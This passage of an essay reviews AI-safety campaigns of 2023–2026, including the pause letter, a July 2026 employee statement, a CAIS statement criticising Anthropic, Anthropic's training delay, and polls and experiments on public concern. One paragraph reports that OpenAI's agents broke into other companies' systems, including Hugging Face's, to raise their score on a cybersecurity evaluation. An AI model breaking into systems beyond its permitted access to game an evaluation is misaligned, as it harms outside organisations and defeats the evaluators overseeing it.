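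Companies can also ignore a campaign, as they ignored the pause letter. Nobody could have enforced the letter's demand precisely, because there was no agreed way to measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei objects that researchers had no good use for the extra time in 2023, because that year's models were too weak to show the behaviour that worried people, and studying them would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. He was running a competing AI company, so he had other reasons to dislike a pause, but his argument explains why a delay may be worth more once models show that behaviour and researchers have tools to study it.

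### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a new statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, but the leading companies continued to build stronger models.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, followed in July 2026. The signatories said that automated AI research might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools" needed to slow development deliberately, but they did not ask for a pause. They wanted these tools because without them no company or country could check that its rivals were slowing down too.

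Benchmarks also influenced advocacy by giving campaigners evidence to cite, as METR's time horizon did. Dawn Song, who signed the statement, cited results from two of her security benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitGym, as evidence that AI agents could find and exploit flaws in real software. Support for the statement was broad but shallow. The Decoder reports that Joshua Achiam, who co-authored Safety Gym, signed but wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take. It also reports that two non-profits helped organise the statement.

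A security incident that summer seems to have influenced the companies at least as much. A group of OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, while trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, paused the company's model training and later said it might have to pace development. Amodei said he changed his mind about slowing down because of this incident and the speed at which AI had begun to improve AI. He had signed the employees' statement and he borrowed its title, but he did not name any campaign among his reasons.

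By then, Anthropic had made some temporary changes to its own pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee whose non-profit had helped organise the July statement, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, and called this the key to making commitments verifiable.

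On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say Anthropic is racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, even though it warns that such AI could escape human control. They also say it uses "safety branding" to attract investors and staff while weakening its promises. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) calls the signatories a "rare coalition". Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, lists safety researchers, critics of AI's present harms, and accelerationists who want AI as quickly as possible. The signatories include MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and Irving, who had by then left AISI to help found the alignment organisation Resolution.

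The breadth of the coalition suggests that a campaign about AI risk need not divide people along the usual lines. But the signatories could agree on an accusation more easily than on a remedy, and unlike the employees in July, who made a specific request, they didn't say what Anthropic could do to satisfy them. The share sale went ahead and raised more than $81 billion, the largest sum ever for a first sale of shares (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatories.

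On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he attributed the delay to a need for better security and alignment, and said no incident had prompted it. The timing of the announcement, 12 days after the CAIS statement, is not evidence that the statement caused the delay. Amodei did not say when he had made the decision, and he may well have made it before the 18th, since training was due to start in November. He had also been arguing for a slower pace since September.

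Anthropic's reassignment of staff matters more for the direction of research than the delay itself. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that build and run stronger models to projects such as alignment. That number is equal to about a sixth of the 600 technical safety researchers McAleese counted across the field in 2025. No library, benchmark or grant in the earlier cases has a documented effect that large on what people work on. It is unclear how long the employees will stay on these projects, or whether they will study neglected problems or the company's most urgent ones.

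Lifland thought the announcement was a step in the right direction but did not go far enough. His group estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei's view that stopping development is "infeasible and undesirable".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that he asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, researchers can influence companies through their choice of employer as well as through letters. His evidence is his own experience, and his account reflects well on Anthropic. Amodei also proposes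 laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. If Congress adopts his ideas, more companies will need the kinds of tests that METR and AISI run.

### Opinion polls and experiments

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties. That gives politicians a reason to listen to campaigners, and it suggests that AI has not yet split voters by party as climate change did. But a poll can't show how much of this worry came from campaigns rather than from job losses, news about hacking agents, or people's own use of chatbots.

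*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports experiments in which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Some participants read that AI could cause a catastrophe, while others read about present harms such as bias, or about benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more concerned about it, but no less concerned about present harms. This is evidence against a common criticism of the 2023 letters, that talk of extinction draws attention away from problems people already have. In every group, people remained more worried about present harms than about catastrophe. The experiments measured opinions just after people read a few headlines, so they can't show whether a campaign has a lasting effect or changes how anyone votes.

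There seems to be no comparable study of research agendas. Someone could compare the publications of academics who signed the pause letter, before and after March 2023, with those of similar academics who did not sign, as Furman and Teodoridis did for Kinect users. The comparison would have the same weakness as Furman and Teodoridis's figures for outsiders, because people who sign a letter about AI risk may already be planning to work on it.
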